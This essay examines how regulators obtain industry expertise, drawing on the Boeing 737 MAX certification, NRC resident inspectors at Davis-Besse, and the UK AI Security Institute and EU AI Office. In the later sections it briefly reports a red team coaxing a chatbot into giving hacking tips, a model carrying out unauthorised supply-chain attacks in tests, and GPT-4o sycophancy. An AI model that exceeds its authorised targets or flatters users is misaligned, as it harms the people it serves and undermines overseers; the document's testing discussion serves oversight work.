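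An official who received the same files as the agent could make the same mistake and, like the agent, not notice it. Officials given code and instructions would also need access to someone who could point out what these omit, and that person might be reluctant to help. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals complete simulated work tasks and then decide whether their employer could reuse the material. The participants were less willing to let AI systems use it than other people, and many worried about losing control or being replaced. Those who agreed to AI use were less likely to share their conversations than their finished work or written reasoning. The participants worked in fields such as sales and human resources, but if engineers feel the same way, labs may lose the kind of record that let Allspaw reconstruct Etsy's outage.

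Automation may also reduce the number of people who have this knowledge. In Ide's model of how skills pass from experts to novices, the best experts need fewer novices once machines take over junior tasks. The displaced novices learn from less able experts, so good practice spreads more slowly even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Good practice can instead spread faster if automation saves experts so much supervision that they can take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but nobody has yet tracked who the displaced novices learn from.

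In the pessimistic case, an AI lab would have fewer engineers who had diagnosed a failing service themselves, so a regulator would have fewer people to hire or consult. An official who joined a team at the lab would mostly learn to supervise agents, which is useful for oversight but gives little practice in recognising when an agent's diagnosis is wrong.

Old faults could provide some of the missing practice. Jiang and colleagues improved their agent by making it rewrite existing parts of a project, compare its version with the real one and record what it had overlooked. Similarly, junior engineers and officials could try to find the three faults from the complaints, test scores and change logs of August 2025 before reading the postmortem. This would only be possible if Anthropic kept those records and was willing to share them.

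## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX: relying on the manufacturer's engineers

A regulator that lacks the expertise of a company's engineers can ask some of them to act on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this when it certifies a new type of aircraft. Under a system called delegation, the manufacturer's engineers check tests, calculations and designs, and officially find that parts of the aircraft meet FAA rules. This lets the FAA use the engineers' know-how without anyone having to write it down, but it relies on people whose employer wants the aircraft approved. The FAA delegated most of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two 737 MAX airliners later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

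### Judging people instead of machines

According to the sociologist John Downer's *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), Congress authorised the use of manufacturers' engineers in the 1920s, and the practice may have begun simply as a way to save labour. The manufacturers paid most of the cost, so the government could have far more people checking aircraft than it could afford to employ. As aircraft grew more complex, the FAA came to need the engineers' knowledge too. In 1989 an internal review found that the agency had delegated almost all the work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its own staff did not know the system well enough to help set the tests or verify that it met the rules. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of delegated engineers per member of the FAA's certification staff rose from about three to eleven.

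Certifying a new airliner raises a great many questions that can require an insider's judgement, even about tests that look simple. To find out whether a jet engine can survive a collision with birds, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The bird has to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, which may be the edge or the root of a fan blade, depending on the design. The rules set the bird's speed at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the speed limit at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird would put less stress on the blade, because the blade would probably cut a smaller slice from the bird. The Air Line Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this.

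Downer concluded that regulators cannot judge such technology directly, so they judge the people who build it. He called this "second-order" regulation and made the same case in a 2010 article, *Trust and technology*. FAA staff could not design an airliner, but they have what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. By talking constantly with engineers, they learn who is careful, who is honest and which designs worry their colleagues. An official who assessed technology for Britain's Ministry of Defence said he had found groups he would not trust "to program a fruit machine" in the same organisation as others fit for safety-critical work.

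Critics have long complained that the delegated engineers have a conflict of interest. Several official investigations largely dismissed the complaint, arguing that manufacturers have their own reasons to build safe aircraft. After a series of accidents involving the DC-10, for example, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer found this argument credible but incomplete, because a manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new model. He also thought the complaint was largely moot, since the FAA would depend on the manufacturers' knowledge however it organised the work.

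He was probably right about the dependence. But a regulator can judge people only if it deals with them, and the FAA was changing how it dealt with them.

### Fewer conversations, more delegation

Under the older system, the FAA appointed each engineer individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a programme for delegating to a company as a whole, and by 2009 it had fully introduced it. Boeing could now appoint and manage its own representatives, with little FAA involvement. One aim was to reduce the number of questions that reached the FAA's specialists, so Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the specialists. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes the change.

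The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how this worked in practice. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a representative with a problem had to try to resolve it inside Boeing first. Boeing's guidelines allowed representatives to contact the FAA directly only to clarify one of the agency's documented methods for showing compliance, and they then had to give Boeing's certification unit a summary of the conversation.

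Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 people in the unit. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

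The FAA could dismiss a representative, but it seldom did. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites an earlier case in which more than three years passed between the FAA's first concerns about an engineer's work and its refusal to renew his appointment.

### How MCAS changed

The software at the centre of both crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, the control column became easier to pull the further back it went, but the rules require the force to change smoothly. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft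 had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military tanker, and initially intended the MAX version only for high speeds. During flight tests it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when close to stalling, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not update its safety assessment. It also did not add the extension to the certification plans it had given the FAA.

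In March 2016, while redesigning MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA group in charge of pilot training agreed. Its staff did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

Some of Boeing's representatives knew more than the FAA did. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives four examples:

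| What Boeing knew | What its representatives did | What they told the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| In 2013, staff feared that emphasising MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training | One approved a plan to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, called speed trim | The FAA heard about MCAS, but as a modification of speed trim |
| Early in the programme, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Several knew of the result between 2015 and 2018 | Nothing |
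| In 2016, a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim when MCAS activated repeatedly | One questioned the repeated activation; Boeing found no breach of requirements and made minor adjustments | Nothing about the concern |
| In 2017, an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | One knew of the fault | Nothing |

No rule specifically required the representatives to pass on their concerns. Boeing told the committee that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and called it new. This is compatible with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's findings. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but Boeing had scattered the description across several documents, which did not make clear what signals the system used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA at first kept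 the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated that review to Boeing. The panel believed that fully informed specialists would probably have demanded a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots control with the column.

### Four seconds

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it activated by mistake. Under FAA guidance, test pilots waited before correcting a fault, often allowing one second to notice it and three to react. Boeing used the same four seconds to predict how airline pilots would respond. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Boeing also assumed that pilots would undo each movement before the next one, and therefore that repeated activations would be no worse than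 one.

But a test pilot knows which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second figure dated back decades, to a time when crews constantly watched the autopilot. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. Boeing ran no human-factors tests designed for MCAS, and did not fully assess pilots' workload if a faulty sensor triggered both MCAS and warnings at once. It kept the four-second assumption despite having the simulator result of more than ten seconds.

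On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while other alarms sounded. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out this remedy, so the next crew did not know about it.

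### Would more expertise have helped?

The FAA had too little expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency had very few human-factors specialists on its certification staff, and that some of the engineers overseeing Boeing had limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX. The shortage was long-standing. Downer cites a 2004 review in which Congress's auditors examined the training records of 90 FAA certification engineers and found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Even without knowing about the simulator test, an experienced engineer might have asked how many sensors MCAS used and what would happen if one failed.

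The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure puts more weight on secrecy and pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived possible "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on two other matters, a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787, and it called this regulatory capture. Having more experts would not have helped if managers ignored them.

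Republicans on the committee dismissed the report as "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel found that Boeing withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS.

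The representatives' questions are the best evidence that the FAA's lack of expertise was not the only problem. They knew the aircraft far better than FAA officials could, and during its development they asked about repeated activation of MCAS and the effect of false sensor readings on it. Their colleagues explained these concerns away, and nobody passed them on to the FAA. If the FAA had hired twice as many specialists but kept the same rules on contact, it would probably still not have heard them. Its lack of expertise did more harm when it delegated the MCAS safety documents without understanding how the system had changed.

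Boeing had recorded the ten-second result in an internal document, and a representative could have reported it in one sentence, so tacit knowledge had little to do with this part of the failure.

### What Congress changed

Congress tried to address both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people an airliner manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and must assign them advisers at the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. A supervisor who interferes with a representative's work can face a civil penalty. For critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates any findings. Under this last rule, the FAA would have had to examine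 for itself Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds.

The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft of both models, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. These certificates confirm that each aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, but they don't test whether the FAA would now notice a dangerous change to the design itself.

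### A good safety record

Delegation has also coincided with a very good safety record. The covering letter of the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and only one passenger death on US airlines in more than ten years. The American figure excludes the MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and it does not show how much delegation contributed compared with, say, pilot training. But most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel did not think extensive delegation was unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed closely involved.

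AI labs may not be able to repeat this success. In a later paper on nuclear power, Downer argues that the way engineers manage airliner reliability is highly specific to aviation. One of aviation's advantages, which he had earlier taken from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that everyone sees a crash at once, and the victims can include influential people. A bad AI release can do harm that is much harder to see. A lab would then have less to fear if its own staff approved a faulty model, so an AI regulator that copied aviation's system of delegation would have less reason to trust those staff.

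### An industry-funded regulator for AI

Proposals made in 2026 would use the industry's expertise differently. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body for the most capable AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days later, says that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later companies would have to take part to release a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal,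 which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been involved in developing.

These plans seem to assume that most people who can test such models work in the industry, and that industry money can bring enough of them into a separate body. The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three policy researchers, agrees that this expertise has increasingly moved to private companies, but it raises concerns about the funding, which it compares to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies took fees from the firms whose securities they rated. The article would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe. It also notes that outside testers currently get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time.

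The new body's testers would be more independent than Boeing's representatives because they would not work for the company they were judging. But they would have 30 days or less with a nearly finished model, whereas Boeing's representatives worked on the MAX for years. The FAA received the hazard analysis for MCAS too late to influence the design, and testers who arrived just before a release could have the same problem. They might find that a model could help with a cyberattack, but they would not learn that one of the lab's engineers had objected to it months earlier unless the lab had a duty to tell them.

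## Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants: learning beside the operators

The testers that Hassabis proposed would have up to 30 days with each AI model. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations two inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant, where they may stay for up to ten years. These resident inspectors work for the government, but they have offices at the plant and see its staff and machinery every day.

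### An office inside the plant

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors travelled to plants from regional offices and spent much of each visit reading records. The NRC acknowledged in a paper of the time that this approach "must place considerable confidence in records" because inspectors had little time to check things directly. After a trial that began in 1974, the agency moved 20 inspectors to 20 plants in the summer of 1978, less than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) reported plans for at least two residents at each site. It advised the NRC to use them to supplement the regional inspectors rather than replace them.

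By 2022 the NRC had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, walk around the plant, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it has recorded. They also hear safety complaints from employees and sometimes inspect at weekends or outside normal hours. In its guidance, the NRC (2026) tells them not to get in the operators' way when something goes wrong in the control room.

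Federal regulations require the company to give residents the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. According to an early NRC report to Congress, a resident walked around without an escort and got documents without help. A resident can therefore question a mechanic directly, whereas Boeing's representatives had to take most problems to their own company before they could talk to the FAA.

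Some residents served in the navy's nuclear programme, some worked in the industry, and others come straight from college. They may now bring less experience than they once did. An older NRC analysis found that residents' relevant experience outside the agency had fallen from 10.4 years to 4.0. The NRC therefore provides much of their training. Its *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) sets out courses, work with mentors, a check that the inspector is ready for the site and a practical assessment before a board.

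Inspectors also practise on full-size control-room simulators at the agency's training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Instructors there can stage a failed pump or a burst pipe, which nobody would cause in a real reactor for training. This adds a little practice to the inspectors' mostly interactional expertise, but does not qualify them to run a plant.

### Scaffolding, insulation and sandbags

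Residents can find some problems without great expertise. In August 2013 the resident at the Ginna plant in New York State noticed that scaffolding was stopping a sprinkler system from working fully, according to an NRC blog post republished by Kearney (2014). Procedures required the workers to ask the plant's fire department for approval. They had not done so, and an inspector who read only the approvals would have missed the problem.

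Residents can also stop a company from looking too narrowly at a fault. In December 1998, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a leaking valve and planned to repair it without removing the insulation around it. Boric acid in the reactor's cooling water had recently corroded three of the eight nuts on another valve, and an NRC inspector questioned the plan. When the workers took off the insulation, they found a second leak that ran about three-quarters of the way round a joint. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, which describes the episode, notes that the inspection report then praised the company's efforts. The inspection report's summary left out that an inspector had prompted them, so a manager who read it would have thought better of the plant than the inspector had reason to.

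Inspectors can test a written procedure by asking staff to demonstrate it. At the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, the plan for a severe flood was to stack sandbags on top of the floodgates. When a visiting team asked to see this in September 2009, staff could not do it, because the tops of the gates were too narrow to hold enough bags (NRC records give the details). The owner had to improve its defences, and in 2011 the Missouri River flooded the site. *The NRC In Action*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the agency had done its job but stopped short of crediting the inspection with preventing an accident. However, the credit for this discovery belongs to the visiting team, not to the plant's resident inspectors.

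### The rust at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, just over three years after the inspector's question about the valve, workers at Davis-Besse found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the pressurised water. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

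The residents already knew of most of the signs:

- After a repair in 1999, the reactor was still losing 0.15 to 0.25 gallons of water a minute to unidentified leaks. The rate had once been about 0.06, but the limit was 1.
- The plant's air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998. Staff cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- From May 1999, the filters on the radiation monitors collected fine particles of rust, which a laboratory thought had probably come from a very small steam leak.
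- During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, the company photographed rust-coloured acid on the lid itself.

A company official said he had shown the photographs to one of the two residents. The resident did not remember seeing them, but told GAO he would not have thought them significant, because he did not know what the rust and acid might indicate. Dry acid crystals are usually harmless, but a red-brown colour is a sign that steel is corroding. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had received training on this. Some NRC staff knew of tests in which boric acid solution ate away about four inches of steel a year, fast enough to get through the lid in about 20 months.

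This is an example of what Harry Collins called mismatched salience. The specialists did not realise that residents needed to hear about the tests, and the residents did not know that the rust was worth mentioning to a specialist. The knowledge was not hard to put into words, and the NRC later included it in a training module.

The residents also trusted the company's explanation that the acid came from leaking flanges above the lid. But the company's own inspection in 1999 had found no leaking flanges, a contradiction that someone with no training in corrosion could have noticed.

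### What the reviews found

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. It also found that the agency had been short of staff. Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector for about a year from November 1998, as the warning signs were increasing. In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at other single-reactor sites in the region. NRC managers regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and were busy with three other plants that had shut down for long periods.

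The NRC's inspector general found that residents had told the regional office about the leaks many times, but managers ordered no inspection in 2000 to check that the company had dealt with them. The residents also did not pass on the company's report about the acid on the lid. NRC headquarters did not have that report in November 2001, when it allowed the plant to run past a December deadline for inspecting its nozzles. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, the NRC official Samuel Collins (2004) accepted that the case was "an institutional failure on the part of the NRC". Residents now had to review trends twice a year to notice small problems that might together point to a large one.

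GAO also criticised the NRC, which objected that GAO had overlooked how heavily the agency must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. The objection had some merit, because the plant's owner had told an NRC commissioner in April 2001 that workers had cleaned the lid during earlier shutdowns, when they had cleaned only part of it. But checking such statements is one of the main reasons for having inspectors on site. A resident inspector could have asked to watch the company's video of the lid, which showed the deposits.

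### Ten years in one place

When the programme was new, Congress worried that residents would not know enough about every part of a plant, and that daily contact with its staff would make them less objective. Davis-Besse mainly supports the first worry, although the residents' faith in the company's explanation suggests that the second was partly justified. The NRC discourages residents from socialising with plant employees, requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with those employees, and limits how long they may stay at one site.

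In September 2025 the commissioners raised this limit from seven years to ten (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). They did so because the agency was struggling to fill the posts, not because anyone had shown that inspectors stay objective for ten years. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, argued that having to move at least every seven years put people off the job. The commissioners also opened the job to more kinds of scientist and offered residents up to three years of full-time remote work at the end of a tour.

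A longer stay could help or hurt an inspector's judgement. An inspector who had spent a decade at Davis-Besse would have remembered when the air coolers rarely needed cleaning, but might also have watched the cleaning become routine and stopped asking about it.

Staffing had improved by 2025 but was still a problem. Seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent of full staffing that year (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*). The NRC also got a red rating on its measure of whether residents gain enough varied experience to stay objective, and it blamed the rating on a government shutdown. It expected to lose 291 people, or about 10.8 per cent of its entire staff, in the 2025 fiscal year (NRC, 2025).

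Residents are now taking on more of the inspection work. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announced a 38 per cent cut in routine inspection hours, on the grounds that plants had become safer and some inspections rarely found anything. Each plant keeps its two residents. According to Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (2026), they will take over some inspections from visiting specialists, with extra training where needed. The main engineering team will come every three years instead of every year.

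The team that checks whether a company fixes its own problems will also come every three years, with two fewer members. At Davis-Besse, such inspections were about two and a half years apart, and the task force thought an earlier one might have exposed the company's failure to find the leak. The NRC plans to review the combined effect of the changes and can restore inspections if safety declines.

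### Examiners inside the banks

US bank supervisors have also worked inside the firms they oversee. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners at the largest banks. After the crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not done more. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Some thought that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and pushed less firmly for fixes.

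That is one person's impression, and people explaining a disaster may be too ready to find a cause. But if it is even roughly right, a limit of seven or ten years comes far too late to prevent capture. Beim also found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and that seeking consensus weakened their warnings. He recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so. Rotating examiners would not have solved this problem, because the pressure to keep quiet came from inside the Fed.

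### Could an AI lab have residents?

Nuclear inspectors work under conditions that AI labs mostly lack:

| Condition | US nuclear plants | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable designs | Many reactors have run since the 1970s | Labs replace models and serving software every few months |
| Licensed operators | The NRC licenses the people who operate the reactor | Nobody needs a licence to train or serve a model |
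| Simulators | Inspectors train on copies of control rooms | No standard simulator exists, though labs could replay old faults |
| Common incident record | The NRC sends warnings and lessons to all plants | Labs mostly choose which failures to explain; California and the EU require reports of some serious incidents |
| Legal right of entry | Residents have the same access as employees | No US law gives inspectors a standing right to enter |

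Legislators could fairly easily give inspectors a legal right to enter AI labs. Outside evaluators have already worked inside labs, but only with the labs' permission. A common incident record would also help, provided that inspectors had time to read it. The NRC had warned plants about boric acid for years, and it issued only about six bulletins and generic letters a year on all subjects. The regional inspector who covered the 2000 shutdown at Davis-Besse still did not know about the warnings on acid and corrosion.

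The lack of stable designs is harder to fix. NRC residents take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years. An AI lab might replace its models several times in that period, so a resident there would need to keep learning from the engineers and would depend on their goodwill more than a nuclear inspector does. Simulators might be easier to provide for AI than for reactors, since copying old software and a faulty model costs less than building a control room. Reproducing a fault that appears only under load would cost more.

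A resident inspector at an AI lab would learn little by walking around, because most of the work happens on screens. The equivalent of an unescorted walk through a nuclear plant would be access to the lab's dashboards, test results and internal chat, and a seat in release meetings. In April 2025, a resident at OpenAI with this access could have read the channel in which staff discussed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. The resident would still have had to see that the discussion mattered and tell someone with the power to act.

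Two residents at each of six leading labs would be only 12 people, compared with the NRC's 150. But two people could not follow training, testing and serving in any depth, so they would need specialists to consult. The residents at Davis-Besse had specialists in their own agency who knew what boric acid could do to steel. An AI regulator would also have to make sure its residents knew when to call its specialists.

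## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office: hiring people from the labs

A government that wants to know what lab engineers know can hire some of them. Britain has gone further with this than most countries. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched what is now the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests AI models, often before their release, but has no power to regulate the companies that make them. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents from AI labs, fine them and order a model off the market, but only 38 people work on its AI safety team.

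### A tour of duty at £145,000

The AI Security Institute listed "over 30 technical staff" on an older web page. By mid-2026 it had more than 100, from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. She presumably learned more there about how the company makes decisions than about how its servers fail, so a recruit's former employer is only a rough guide to what the recruit knows.

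Nobody at the institute below the senior leaders can earn more than £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". The institute's budget is £66 million a year, so it could afford to pay somewhat more. A hundred people on £145,000 would cost £14.5 million, or 22 per cent of the budget. But it could not match the labs, since paying a hundred people £2 million each would cost three times the budget.

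The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing power. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Civil service hiring rules were a further obstacle, as Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, describes in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels are meant to be fair, but they can make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills. Rigid promotion rules frustrate people after they join. The institute tried "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep interviews and oversight.

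Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, had put money into Anthropic in its early days. He sold those shares after joining the institute, so that he would not have a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026, and few people would give up a gain like that. A researcher who holds no shares but hopes to work at a lab later also has a conflict of interest, which is harder to remove.

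The institute's leadership has changed quickly. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. Leung became vice-chair in September, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and by the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Wallich now works for a non-profit in the United States. In its account of its staff, the institute says where they came from, but not how long they stay or how many return to a lab. Those figures would show whether permanent hires stay or whether their jobs work more like long secondments.

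### What the testers can do

In one exercise with OpenAI, the institute's red team, which simulates attacks, tried to get past the safeguards on the company's newest chatbot. After about six hours, the team got the chatbot to give hacking tips. The team tells companies about the weaknesses it finds, and they try to fix them and report back.

Xander Davies, who leads the red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard, so people can evidently learn to find such weaknesses without having worked at a lab. Lab experience probably helps more with explaining them. A company may protect a chatbot in several ways at once, such as training the model to refuse and running a second program that scans its replies. Someone who has built such defences can work out which ones failed and knows what the company's engineers will need to reproduce the attack.

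Some of the institute's know-how concerns testing. In July 2026 it warned that low-budget tests can understate how good a model is at hacking, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). One reason is that a model that rarely succeeds may need many attempts. If it has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at each independent attempt, it has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a 98 per cent chance in 200. A tester who stops after ten will probably record a failure, even though a determined attacker would keep trying.

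The AI Security Institute has turned part of this experience into free software. One tool helps evaluators follow what an agent did in a long transcript and decide which parts to read closely. Another helps them use computing power on the tests they will learn the most from.

The institute can also choose what to test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test in which the model never went beyond its authorised target. In September the institute ran simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The tests measured different things, so both results can be right, but an official who had only OpenAI's would have thought the model better behaved than it was.

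### Testing a model and running a service

The institute's researchers test models every day, and they learn quickly because an attack either works or fails. Kahneman and Klein would expect sound intuition to develop under these conditions. But nobody at the institute keeps a chatbot running for millions of people. A tester chooses the prompts and can repeat a test, whereas an engineer with a failing service has to work from other people's complaints while the damage continues, and decide whether an untested repair is riskier than waiting.

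The faults that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025 arose in the software serving models that had already been released, so a test before release would not have found them. Wallich says more generally that some problems appear only once companies and agencies are using a system, and that evaluation lags behind.

The AI Security Institute does not seem to be recruiting mainly for operational experience. In a 2026 advertisement for its model transparency team, it asked for expertise in technical AI safety or broader experience of research and development on the most advanced language models. A candidate could have either without having been on call for a live service. An engineer who came from a serving team would have little chance to stay in practice. The institute runs its own secure environment for dangerous tests, and in October it published an account of recent security changes and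 remaining work. Maintaining that environment must teach its engineers something about operations, but the users are researchers who know they are running experiments.

The institute could still use a few people who have repaired a failing service. Even if they did no more repairs, they could read a company's postmortem and notice, for example, that the engineers had never compared one group of servers with another.

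### How quickly a recruit's knowledge ages

Specific technical facts go out of date fastest. An engineer who left Anthropic a few years ago might still advise against an exact search for the most probable tokens, which was once far too slow but took little extra time by September 2025. Knowledge of what the best models can do also goes out of date quickly, because labs replace their models every few months.

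Knowledge of how things go wrong stays useful for longer. Someone who left Meta in 2022, after the bug in its tensor-parallel code, could still have told Hugging Face years later to test that kind of code separately.

A recruit's sense of whom to believe probably fades at a rate in between. Collins lost track of many of the physicists he studied within a few years, and people change jobs often in AI, so a recruit may lose touch with a former team even sooner.

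The AI Security Institute can slow this down by hiring new people and by working with the labs. It has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches". But The New York Times reports that its researchers get no information about how the leading models are trained. Both may be true if companies discuss their safeguards with the institute but keep their training methods to themselves. Staff hired from the labs would then stay up to date on safeguards, but they would know about training runs only from their time at the lab.

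### Legal powers in Brussels

In 2024, before the AI Office had any enforcement powers, Reuel, Soder and colleagues argued in *Position* that governments were writing rules they lacked the tools and staff to enforce. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but nobody outside a company could check whether it was training such a model. The Act also required state-of-the-art evaluations, but none existed for many risks. Reuel and colleagues wanted more technical experts inside government to set priorities, turn policies into precise rules and check compliance.

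The AI Office now has some of these experts. In July 2026 a Commission official said it had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

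The office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), they have experience in advanced AI, engineering, technical auditing and industry, and advise on matters such as evaluation methods and which models pose systemic risk. The office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a computer scientist at Oxford. Independent experts are harder for a company to influence, but they are also less likely to know about recent changes inside a lab.

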